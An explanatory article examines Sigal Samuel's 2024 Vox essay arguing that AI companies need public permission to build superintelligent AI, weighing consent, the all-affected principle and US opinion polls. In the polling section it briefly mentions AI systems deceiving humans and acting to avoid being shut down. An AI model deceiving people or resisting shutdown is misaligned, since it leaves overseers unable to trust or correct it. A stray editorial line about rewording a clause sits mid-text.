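# Sigal Samuel's Vox essay on public permission for building superintelligent AI

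## What does the essay say, and what prompted it?

"AI companies are trying to build god. Shouldn't they get our permission first?" is a short opinion essay by the journalist Sigal Samuel about who has the right to decide whether anyone should build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses humans. Vox, an American news site, published it in autumn 2024 in Future Perfect, a section on large ethical problems and ways of doing good, and also sent it out as a newsletter. Samuel must have finished it soon after 9 October, because she describes the Nobel Prize in Chemistry announced that day, which went partly to AI researchers, as fresh news.

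Samuel is a senior reporter at Future Perfect who used to edit religion coverage at The Atlantic, so the religious vocabulary in her essay's title is deliberate. On The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, she has discussed how AI successionism, the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir, borrows from old ideas about salvation and transcendence.

Samuel had been writing about the pace of AI since 2023. In an article from that year, which survives in a garbled copy titled *Popular assessment on AI. Most Americans want slow down*, she recalled that hardly anyone in the mainstream had agreed when she first argued for slowing AI down five months earlier. Another 2023 article, which Mind Matters (2023) quoted at length, covered polls and Americans' growing distrust of technology executives. In the 2024 essay, Samuel turns from public opinion to what the public is owed. Most of the essay deals with three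 replies she keeps hearing from people who like the technology: that using AI amounts to consenting to it, that the public knows too little to judge, and that nobody can stop innovation anyway.

### The kind of AI at issue

Samuel welcomes narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task, such as translation. Her best example is protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. Biologists had failed to solve it for fifty years before an AI system did, and she expects the result to help researchers find new drugs.

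Samuel contests artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies and commentators define it differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A news summary on the technology site Slashdot, *OpenAI Expects 'To Raise a Lot More Over Time' From Microsoft*, described the company's goal more loosely as "computer software as intelligent as humans". Superintelligence would be more advanced than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*, describes it as AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

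Samuel treats these differently from a translation program because of the scale of what could go wrong. She grants that the printing press and the telegraph did real harm, but says neither threatened to wipe out humanity or make people subservient to another species. She adds that most Americans do not want AGI, according to polls.

The distinction is less clear in practice than she suggests, partly because she blurs AGI and superintelligence. She describes the AGI project as an attempt to build a general-purpose reasoning machine "that outstrips humans", which is closer to superintelligence by the usual definitions, and her last lines are about "superintelligent AI". This does little harm to her argument, because the companies have also shifted from AGI to superintelligence. The Washington Times (2025) reported Altman's June 2025 view that humanity was close to building superintelligence,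 and RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) listed OpenAI and Meta among the companies that wanted to build it.

Samuel's examples of narrow AI raise another problem. Alongside protein folding, she praises AI that copy-edits a draft for free or writes computer code from plain English. People mostly get those things from ChatGPT and its rivals, general-purpose systems that their makers regard as steps toward AGI. So the line she draws falls somewhere within the development of a single technology, rather than between two, and a public that wanted help with the grocery list but didn't want superintelligent AI would need some way to stop that development partway.

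### What Altman said, and when

Samuel relies mainly on three phrases from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to describe the companies' aims. All three are genuine, but he used them over more than eight years, for different audiences, and they are not all about the same thing.

In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was more certain to arrive but unlikely to kill everyone, whereas superhuman machine intelligence might. In a second post, he argued for government regulation. *Linkpost Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine intelligence*, a repost of both on the forum LessWrong, points out that they predate OpenAI.

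That context changes the quotation somewhat. Altman was then an investor warning about a technology that nobody was close to having, rather than describing his own product. Samuel applies his words to AGI, but he feared something more powerful than an AI that merely matched people at most work. He had not dropped the opinion by the time he ran OpenAI, however. In May 2023 he signed a public statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

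"Break capitalism" comes from a Forbes interview, *Sam Altman Talks ChatGPT And How AGI Can 'Break Capitalism'*, published on 3 February 2023 after a visit to OpenAI's San Francisco offices in mid-January. ChatGPT was then about two months old, and Microsoft had just put $10 billion into the company. Altman said that if AGI "really truly fully happens", "I can imagine all these ways that ...". *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways* (Bove, 2023) reports that he also told Forbes "I love capitalism", while hoping that somebody would find a better system. Two of his other remarks in the interview are more useful to Samuel than the phrase she took from it. He repeated that no single company should own AI and hoard its benefits, and he conceded that OpenAI's own corporate structure might have to change if AGI arrived.

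Altman used the third phrase, "magic intelligence in the sky", in a November 2023 Financial Times interview about getting more money from Microsoft. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"*, he was explaining that ChatGPT, the company's developer tools and its planned store were channels into "our one single product, which is intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky". The phrase can be read as describing a deity, but it seems at least as natural to read it as a whimsical description of cloud computing.

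 (That last clause should read: "and the second reading is at least as natural.")

Altman doesn't use the word "God" in any of the three statements. Others did use it, mostly as an accusation, including two executives who were criticizing their competitors. In April 2024 Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI. Fortune (2024) interpreted this as accusing his rivals of having a God complex. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted a report of the interview under the headline *Mistral CEO Says AI Companies Are Trying to Build God*, which is very close to the headline of Samuel's essay six months later. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta making a similar complaint about people in the industry who talk as if "they think they're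 creating God or something".

Some of the people building AI have rejected the religious comparison. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that it was dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms, or to see companies as shaping the world on their own. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Repudiates Ascribing 'Religious Force' to AI* (2026) reported that Altman has since warned against giving AI religious authority. The title is therefore Samuel's own interpretation. Her argument doesn't depend on it, because it rests only on how powerful the companies expect their systems to be, which they have stated openly.

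### Clark's question

The most interesting person Samuel cites is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, because he asked her question before she did. In a 2023 interview he called it "a real weird thing that this is not a government project". In *Import AI 337*, his newsletter of 21 August that year, Clark (2023) listed things about AI that left him confused and uneasy. The last was "How much permission do AI developers need to get from society before irrevocably changing ..." He compared AI with the social networks and ride-hailing services of the 2010s, whose founders scaled them up with little regard for the societies they were altering. He called this "permissionless invention", described it as Silicon Valley's preferred way of working, and asked whether AI should be developed the same way.

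Clark did not answer the question, and the rest of his newsletter supports Samuel's case less than the question alone does. He worried about people who grow so sure of the danger that they come to favour "extremely authoritarian policy interventions", and wondered whether the wish for orderly, choreographed progress was more political taste than logic. He was uneasy about small groups deciding how things ought to go, and he included himself: "I am conscious of my own agency here", he wrote, "and I am made uneasy by it." That worry applies equally to a few companies building AGI and to a few experts or officials forbidding it. Clark did think that "something must be done". His newsletter is good evidence that an insider took the question of permission seriously, but not that he shared Samuel's answer.

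### The benefits on offer

Samuel was writing when AI companies were making their most ambitious promises. The year before, in *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had predicted "astonishing" gains in economic growth and quality of life. They also thought that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult.

Altman went further in "The Intelligence Age", a post on his personal site in September 2024. He wrote that superintelligence might be possible in "a few thousand days", a line Morris (2024) highlighted in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. He expected people to do things within a couple of decades "that would have seemed like magic to our grandparents". Children would have virtual tutors for any subject, and everyone would have a team of AI experts. Further ahead, he expected humanity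 to fix the climate, settle space and discover all of physics. He also warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource and mainly a tool for the rich. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, found the promises grandiose and vague, and wondered whether the timing was related to the $6 billion or more that OpenAI was then raising.

Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October. It is far more detailed, at about 14,000 words, and covers the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running in so many copies that it amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei discusses biology, neuroscience, economic development, governance, and work and meaning, according to daHIFI's (2024) summary on the discussion site MetaFilter,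 *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*. His boldest claim is that such systems could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, defeating most diseases. MetaFilter's users were largely scathing. One asked who would pay for all the laboratories the geniuses would need, and what incentive they would have to do so.

These promises matter to Samuel's distinction because her case is easiest to accept if narrow AI can deliver most of the benefits. The public could then refuse AGI and give up little. Amodei thinks otherwise. He asks readers to picture a virtual biologist who designs and directs experiments, rather than a tool for analysing data, and he expects the great acceleration to come from that generality. If he is right, refusing AGI could mean decades more of diseases that it might have cured. The public would then lose more by refusing, but that would not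 show who is entitled to make the decision.

Neither man had much to say on that question in 2024. Both assumed that somebody would build the technology, and wrote about how to make it go well. OpenAI later made somewhat more room for the public. In April 2026 it published a paper of policy ideas for coping with superintelligence. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that these were ideas OpenAI invited others to refine, challenge or "choose among through the democratic process". The choice OpenAI offered was among ways of handling the economic effects.

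Samuel argues that a few companies have no right to decide on everyone's behalf to build a technology that, by their own account, could remake or end human life. She quotes a Roman proverb, "What touches all should be decided by all", by which she means that the public should set the general direction, including whether some kinds of AI should exist at all, and leave the technical detail to others.

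## Why should the public's permission be needed, and does the argument hold?

Samuel never sets her argument out in steps, but it is short enough to reconstruct:

1. AGI would affect everyone, perhaps irreversibly, and might kill everyone.
2. Everyone should have a say in a decision that affects everyone.
3. The public has not agreed to AGI.
4. So AI companies have no right to go ahead on their own authority.

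She supports some of these claims better than others. For the stakes, she relies on the builders' own statements, such as Altman's 2015 warning. That is a fair way to argue with the companies, who can hardly accuse her of exaggerating, but it won't persuade readers who think, as Mensch does, that AGI is a fantasy. She works hardest to show that the public has not agreed. She gives the least support to the claim that everyone should have a say. She answers the objection that the public is ignorant, but her only positive support is the proverb and a comparison with nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and messages to extraterrestrials. She also argues that people can stop a technology if they want to. This supports none of the premises, but without it the conclusion would make no practical difference.

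### Is using AI a form of consent?

Samuel rejects the claim that the public has consented to what AI companies are doing because ChatGPT gained 100 million active users within two months of its launch. Consent, she says, normally means informed consent, which people give freely and with knowledge of what is at stake. She argues that users lack this knowledge. Few realise, for instance, that generative AI uses so much energy that Google and Microsoft are backing away from their climate pledges. She also argues that users aren't entirely free to opt out. She stays on X, formerly Twitter, only because her profession treats it as important, and she cites a survey in which many young people wished that nobody had invented social media but felt pressure to use it anyway. She adds that consenting to a chatbot doesn't mean consenting to AGI.

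Her points about ignorance and pressure prove less than she wants. A user could learn how much electricity chatbots use and keep using them, and electricity isn't what makes AGI alarming. If the fear of falling behind at work cancels consent, then a lot of people don't consent to owning a phone or a car. Her distinction between a chatbot and AGI is much better, and she could have relied on it alone. A ChatGPT subscriber helps to pay for AGI research without having approved it, just as a driver who buys petrol helps to pay for new oil wells.

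Even so, consent is the wrong model for what Samuel is asking for, because people can consent only for themselves. A programmer who uses a chatbot every day by choice, has read about the risks, and would be delighted to see superintelligence has given informed consent by any reasonable standard, both to using the chatbot and to the larger project. But if superintelligence goes wrong, it may also kill his neighbour, who has never opened a chatbot and doesn't intend to, and his consent doesn't give anybody permission to risk her life.

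If the companies asked a member of the public for permission and she said no, in a hospital that would usually settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, informed consent gives a single non-expert a veto over some interventions, even against the will of many expert physicians. This works because a treatment usually concerns one body. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since a doctor typically deals with one patient at a time. AGI would affect everyone, so if each person had a veto, one refusal among eight billion people would end the project. The same rule would have stopped most dams and power stations.

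Samuel needs democratic authorisation, meaning a decision made for a whole public through a procedure accountable to it, which also binds those who disagree. A legislature could authorise AGI over the neighbour's objection, or forbid it over the programmer's. Individual consent would protect the neighbour better, but nobody could collect it from the whole world. Authorisation is feasible, but it means some people must live with a risk they refused. Samuel shifts from individual consent to authorisation. She defines consent much as a doctor would, and then asks companies and governments to respect the public's "general wishes", which are a matter of majorities.

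The companies also have a better reply than the one about users, and Samuel does not consider it. They work under the laws of elected governments, which could have forbidden AGI research but had not. In a free society, people don't usually need permission to do what the law allows. A parliament that debates AGI and votes to allow it has made that decision for its public. But if legislators never considered the question, the absence of a ban is not a decision, and it is a weak defence for exposing other people to a risk of death.

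### Does the public know enough to decide?

Other defenders of the companies say that the public is too ignorant to tell innovators how to innovate. They like to quote a line doubtfully attributed to Henry Ford, that if he had asked people what they wanted, they would have said faster horses. Samuel answers that past inventors decided by fiat partly because, before mass communications, nobody could have consulted a whole society about something like the printing press. She then relies on her distinction between general direction and technical detail. Her examples of questions of direction are whether some kinds of AI should exist and whether the government should enforce safety standards before a catastrophe or only punish companies afterwards.

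She takes the distinction from Daniel Colson, executive director of the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that commissions polls on AI. Colson told her in 2023 that policymakers shouldn't look to voters or polls for the specifics of a solution. He thought the right questions for voters were what they wanted out of policy and "what direction do you want society to go in?"

Plato made a version of this objection, arguing that people who need governing should go to someone who knows how to govern, just as a sick man goes to a physician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Condorcet jury theorem as a central reply. If a question has a right answer and voters judge it independently, each with a 51 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent. But if each voter's chance is 49 per cent,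 a majority of 10,001 will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. The theorem is therefore of little use to Samuel unless each voter is more likely than not to be right about AGI. Voters who all take their ideas from the same films and headlines also aren't independent.

Colson's distinction partly addresses this. Experts don't know better than the public what sort of society people want to live in. But whether some kinds of AI should exist is only partly a question of that sort. Two voters who care equally about curing disease and staying alive might still disagree because one puts the chance of extinction at one in five and the other at one in ten thousand. Experts disagree about that number too, which weakens their claim to decide for everyone else but doesn't mean the public has a good estimate.

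Samuel's two replies also fit together somewhat awkwardly. She discounts people's apparent yes to AI because they are uninformed, but wants their no to AGI to count even though they are no better informed about that. She could answer that a surgeon needs a patient's informed consent, and that a confused patient who says no still hasn't given it. This works only if the companies needed permission, which is the point in dispute.

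### Can anyone stop a technology?

Samuel calls it a myth that technological progress is unstoppable, and her examples refute the strong version of that claim. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and they did. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan adds that claims of inevitability about AI deserve distrust because the people who spread them also present themselves as the only ones who can keep humanity safe.

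These cases may not resemble AGI. The 1974 pause was short, and the conference Samuel mentions, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975, largely ended it when scientists there agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Human cloning would make little money. The United States and the Soviet Union could already hit each other with missiles launched from the ground, so they gave up little by keeping warheads out of orbit. Restraint is easy when the forbidden technology isn't worth much to the people who might build it, but AI companies expect AGI to be worth more than anything else they could make.

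The weapons treaties are a closer comparison, because countries really were tempted to build the weapons, and the treaties' record is mixed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the bombs they had. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and then tested a weapon in 2006. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after signing it. Samuel concedes that countries struggle to make these treaties work, but she is right that the world is safer with them.

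Germline modification, meaning changes to human genes that descendants will inherit, shows why an imperfect ban might not be enough for AI. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, in defiance of his own country's guidelines and a broad scientific consensus. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. The damage was limited to a few children and their families, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as Samuel fears, a single violation might be catastrophic. A ban on superintelligence may be easier to enforce, however, because companies have so far needed very large data centres to build their most advanced models, and those are harder to hide than the small room in which a laboratory can edit an embryo.

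AI also differs from a weapon in having many other uses. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private companies should be allowed to build AI for profit if it is like a nuclear weapon, which the United States doesn't let them build. Clark replied that AI is "fundamentally like everything", a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. Banning AI would therefore mean giving up more than banning a bomb does, so society would have to decide which of the factory's products to allow.

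The precedents are weakest as examples of public permission. Scientists both called and ended the 1974 pause. Diplomats negotiated the treaties, and elected politicians in the democracies approved them, which is a kind of authorisation, but Soviet citizens had no such say. Samuel's example of messages to extraterrestrials is weaker still. Some people have called for democratic deliberation before anyone sends one, but astronomers at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico sent theirs in 1974 without consulting the public.

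Samuel leaves out a better precedent from the same recombinant DNA controversy. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of these experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of lay residents to review them. The residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The council agreed in 1977. The case involved only one city and a much smaller danger, but a public body gave conditional permission after ordinary people had learned enough to judge. This suggests that asking the public need not amount to a ban.

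### "What touches all should be decided by all"

Samuel's proverb began as a technical rule about guardians. In 531 the emperor Justinian dealt with the case of a child who had several of them. The sociologist Luhmann (1996) explains in *Quod Omnes Tangit* that one guardian's approval was enough for ordinary business because people who traded with the child's estate had to be able to rely on it. But dissolving the guardianship required every guardian's agreement, since otherwise a guardian might lose the position without even hearing about it. The Latin verb means "approve" rather than "decide", which suits an essay about permission.

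Medieval lawyers extended the rule to politics. By the late thirteenth century, the kings of England and France sometimes quoted it when they summoned representatives to approve extraordinary taxes. An essay in Liberty Fund's *Magna Carta* (2015) concedes that a cynic would find the extension far-fetched, but argues that the jurists had seen a principle of due process in the guardianship rule and thought it applied more widely. The political scientist Nederman (2024), in *Constitutionalism and Consent*, instead regards the maxim as a rhetorical flourish that writers could use for almost any purpose. His main example is the philosopher William of Ockham, who used it in his polemics about Church and state in whatever way his argument required at the time. The maxim's age is therefore no evidence that it is true. But its parliamentary use does fit Samuel's case in one respect, because the representatives'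 approval bound everyone they represented, including people who would have refused.

Political theorists now call this idea the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, introduce it with a story much like Samuel's. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas starts firing sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain and others get worse storms, while the American government is too dysfunctional to intervene. Fung and Gray ask whether the people who get the storms shouldn't have a say even if Americans approved. The political scientist Robert Dahl, to whom many trace the modern principle, stated it only for government decisions. Most of the theorists in Fung and Gray's collection extend it to other bodies, including companies, as Samuel's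 argument requires.

But being affected by a decision can't be enough to earn a vote on it. Robert Nozick pointed out in the 1970s that if four men propose to the same woman, her answer affects all of them deeply, yet none of them gets a vote. A shopkeeper doesn't need a rival's permission to cut prices, even if the cuts ruin the rival. The political theorist Robert Goodin, who defends the principle, writes in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) that it determines who should vote on the matters we settle by voting. Other principles have to determine which matters those are. Samuel therefore can't get from "AGI affects everyone" to "everyone should decide on AGI" with the maxim alone.

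Samuel could close the gap with a narrower rule that nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their agreement or that of an authority that answers to them. This rule would allow the marriage and the price cut but still cover superintelligence as its builders describe it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, mainly criticizes the principle but thinks it clear that only harms can create a right to take part. However, the argument would then depend on the danger to life. If AGI threatened people's jobs and habits but not their lives, the narrower rule wouldn't apply, and Samuel would need a separate argument.

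Another problem is deciding who counts as affected. Lagerspetz summarizes Goodin's 2007 argument that if we count only the people a decision actually affects, we often can't identify them until the decision has been made, which is too late to include them. Goodin concludes that we should count everyone whom any of the possible outcomes might affect. Since almost any choice uses resources that could have gone elsewhere, he accepts that ideally we'd give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle to set boundaries between the groups that make different decisions, and that this reading sets no such boundaries.

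That is a serious problem for most decisions, but it hardly matters for superintelligence, since a technology that might kill everyone or cure most diseases affects everyone, however "affected" is defined. This creates a difficulty for Samuel, because "everyone" then has to mean the whole world, and her polls are of Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of it. A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote to the people who are subject to a law. It would let Americans decide through Congress what American companies may build, while a farmer in Kenya who faced the same risk of death would get no say. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of that view has serious difficulties and needs the all-affected principle to supplement it.

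People can have a say without having a veto or even a vote. Fung and Gray also count speaking in a public forum, joining a protest, and a legal duty on decision makers to consider the effects on outsiders. Lagerspetz's formulation gives every affected adult an equal right to take part, but Fung and Gray find it more natural to give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. That would be hard to apply here, because a woman dying of a disease that AGI might cure has a great deal to lose from delay, while a healthy twenty-year-old could lose sixty years of life from haste. A veto would keep things as they are, which favours the twenty-year-old but is fatal for the dying woman.

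Anna Stilz, one of the critics in the same collection, argues that democratic procedures can protect people's most important interests poorly, since a majority may outvote those with most to lose. If 60 per cent of humanity voted for a system with a one in ten chance of killing everybody, the other 40 per cent might reasonably object. Samuel discusses at length what companies may not do without permission, but she does not address whether there are risks that no majority may permit.

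Finally, future people can't vote at all. Someone could speak for them, but Lagerspetz argues that this wouldn't be participation, because they can't authorise their representative. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, holds that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out doesn't breach the principle. A familiar argument supports something like this view. Large choices change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so a person born in 2200 would usually not have existed had we chosen differently. If humans went extinct, there would be nobody in 2200 to have a complaint. Many people think the loss of all later generations would be the worst thing about human extinction. If they are right, the reason can't be that we denied those generations a vote they were owed.

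## Does the public oppose building AGI?

Samuel writes that "polling shows that most Americans do not want AGI" but gives no figure. She was almost certainly relying on a poll she had reported on in Vox a year earlier, in the article Mind Matters quoted, "AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm 'no thank you.'" The poll's main finding was that 63 per cent of voters thought regulation should aim to prevent superintelligent AI.

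Colson's organisation, the AI Policy Institute, commissioned that poll. YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online between 2 and 6 September 2023, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. The institute's press release, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, highlighted other results, such as the 67 per cent who wanted to restrict the power of AI models.

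The institute campaigns for AI regulation. It announced in the same release that it would "both gauge and shape public opinion" and use what it learned to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The figures may still be right, but a sponsor usually has a large say in what the pollster asks. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue updated until 2024, calls the institute "a pro-caution advocacy organization" and notes that respondents often read brief arguments before answering the institute's questions.

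The poll also doesn't quite match Samuel's sentence, because the 63 per cent were objecting to superintelligence and she wrote "AGI".

### Unease, speed and regulation

Most polls about AI don't mention AGI or superintelligence. They measure unease about AI in daily life, a wish for slower development, or support for regulation, and readers can easily mistake any of these for opposition to AGI.

The best-known measure of unease is Pew Research Center's (2026) survey of 3,488 American adults, conducted in June 2026 with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that the concerned share rose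 from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent by 2023 and has barely moved since. But among adults under 30, it has risen from 42 to 55 per cent since 2023.

Someone answering Pew's question may be thinking about fake videos or a daughter's job prospects rather than AGI. Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* cites an earlier round of this question, along with other surveys of workers and consumers, and concludes that in a vote the public "would likely terminate the entire endeavor". Pew's figures can't support that conclusion, because nearly half the public isn't mainly worried and many people worry about technologies they would never vote to abolish.

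The evidence that Americans want slower AI development is much stronger. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27 per cent answered "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press, 2026). In February, 63 per cent of 5,119 adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The figure was 71 per cent in a YouGov poll in May (YouGov, *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively*,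 2026). None of these pollsters campaigns on AI, and their results agree closely. But people who want slower development may still want AGI to be built.

Support for regulation is just as broad. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. People who want AGI can easily agree with both. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and when AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent trusted neither. This complicates Samuel's argument, because democratic authorisation would have to come from these same politicians.

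### Polls about AGI itself

When Samuel wrote her essay, one of the few surveys on something close to AGI was several years old. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. That is near OpenAI's definition of AGI. According to the AI Impacts catalogue, 31 per cent supported developing it and 27 per cent opposed it, so more than four in ten took neither side. The survey predated ChatGPT, and opinion may well have hardened by 2024, but Samuel's evidence for a majority against AGI was weaker than she suggests.

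Better evidence came a year after the essay, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. The firm Bryson Gillette ran it online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes "expert-level AI", autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It avoids the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". The descriptions respondents read listed what each kind of AI could do, named companies trying to build it, and mentioned that critics warned of serious risks while proponents expected great benefits.

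Respondents answered as follows on how each should be developed. The sponsor's summary, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives the breakdown for expert-level AI.

| View | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
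| Ambiguous (the pollster's label) | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

Samuel is right, by 57 per cent to 17, that people "do not want AGI" if this means they don't want companies to build it under present conditions. She is wrong by a wide margin if it means they don't want it at all, since only 30 per cent permanently oppose even superhuman AI. The first reading is enough for her argument, which requires only that the public hasn't said yes, but it doesn't show public support for a permanent ban.

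Most respondents also saw good reasons to develop advanced AI. Eighty-three per cent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. For superhuman AI, 67 per cent thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66 per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine "whether and how" to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, and technology companies fourth. Samuel, following Colson, wants the public to decide whether to develop it and experts to decide how. Because the poll combined the two questions, the results don't show whether respondents wanted experts to make the whole decision or only the technical part.

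### How firm are these opinions?

Small changes in a question can change the answers a lot. In the AI Policy Institute's first survey, of 1,001 voters in July 2023, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down when the alternative was to develop it more quickly (*Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI as new institute launches*, 2023). The Sentience Institute, a research group, let people say that the pace was fine, and 49 per cent called it too fast (*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*). When the research firm Public First offered "continue around the same pace" as an option, 39 per cent chose it and only 33 per cent chose slowing down. The surveys also differed in their samples and dates, but hardly by enough to explain the 39-point gap between the AI Policy Institute's result and Public First's.

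Stronger measures also get less support. In the AI Policy Institute's July survey, only 49 per cent of the same voters backed a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research. Public First asked about banning new AI research altogether, which 24 per cent thought a good idea and 48 per cent a bad one. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) likewise summed up that year's polls as showing that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. A ban on all AI research goes far beyond what Samuel proposes, since she wants to keep narrow AI.

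Opinion shifts again when the question mentions a drawback to restraint. For *What does the public think about AI?*, Public First made respondents choose between keeping the United States at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries such as China took the lead. Forty-three per cent chose the frontier and 35 per cent responsible development. The Future of Life Institute's options didn't mention a rival, and it is hard to object to waiting until something is safe when waiting has no stated drawback. Some of the institute's respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever they were shown. Among those who worked in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

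Quinnipiac (2026), a university pollster, found in March that 34 per cent of Americans felt they knew "just some" about AI and 19 per cent "hardly anything". Whether knowing more would change their minds depends on how one measures knowledge. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI stopped or made to wait for proof of safety, against 49 per cent of low scorers. This only partly answers the objection that people resist AI out of ignorance, because the quiz covered whether AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects having heard about the dangers. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less worried, and 46 per cent of them supported unrestricted development. They may understand the technology better, work for companies that sell it,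 or overrate their knowledge.

The answers about extinction are the least reliable. AI Impacts compares two 2023 surveys that asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. The median answer was 1 per cent over the next hundred years in one survey, and 15 per cent over the shorter period to 2100 in the other. AI Impacts argues that people's real estimate, if they have one, must be well below 15 per cent, because they rank several other dangers above AI.

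Few people cared a great deal about AI in 2023. Fewer than 1 per cent named it as the most important political issue. In a Fox News poll, 56 per cent were concerned about AI, which ranked it thirteenth of 16 issues. Even the AI Policy Institute conceded that AI was less salient than other issues. It has become more prominent since, and Ortutay and Sanders report that the data centres behind AI featured in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. But voters who are angry about a nearby data centre may still have no opinion about superintelligence.

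All these samples are American. The Future of Life Institute published its poll alongside a public statement against superintelligence. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that nobody building these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and added, "We did", but the institute's poll covered 2,000 people, all in the United States.

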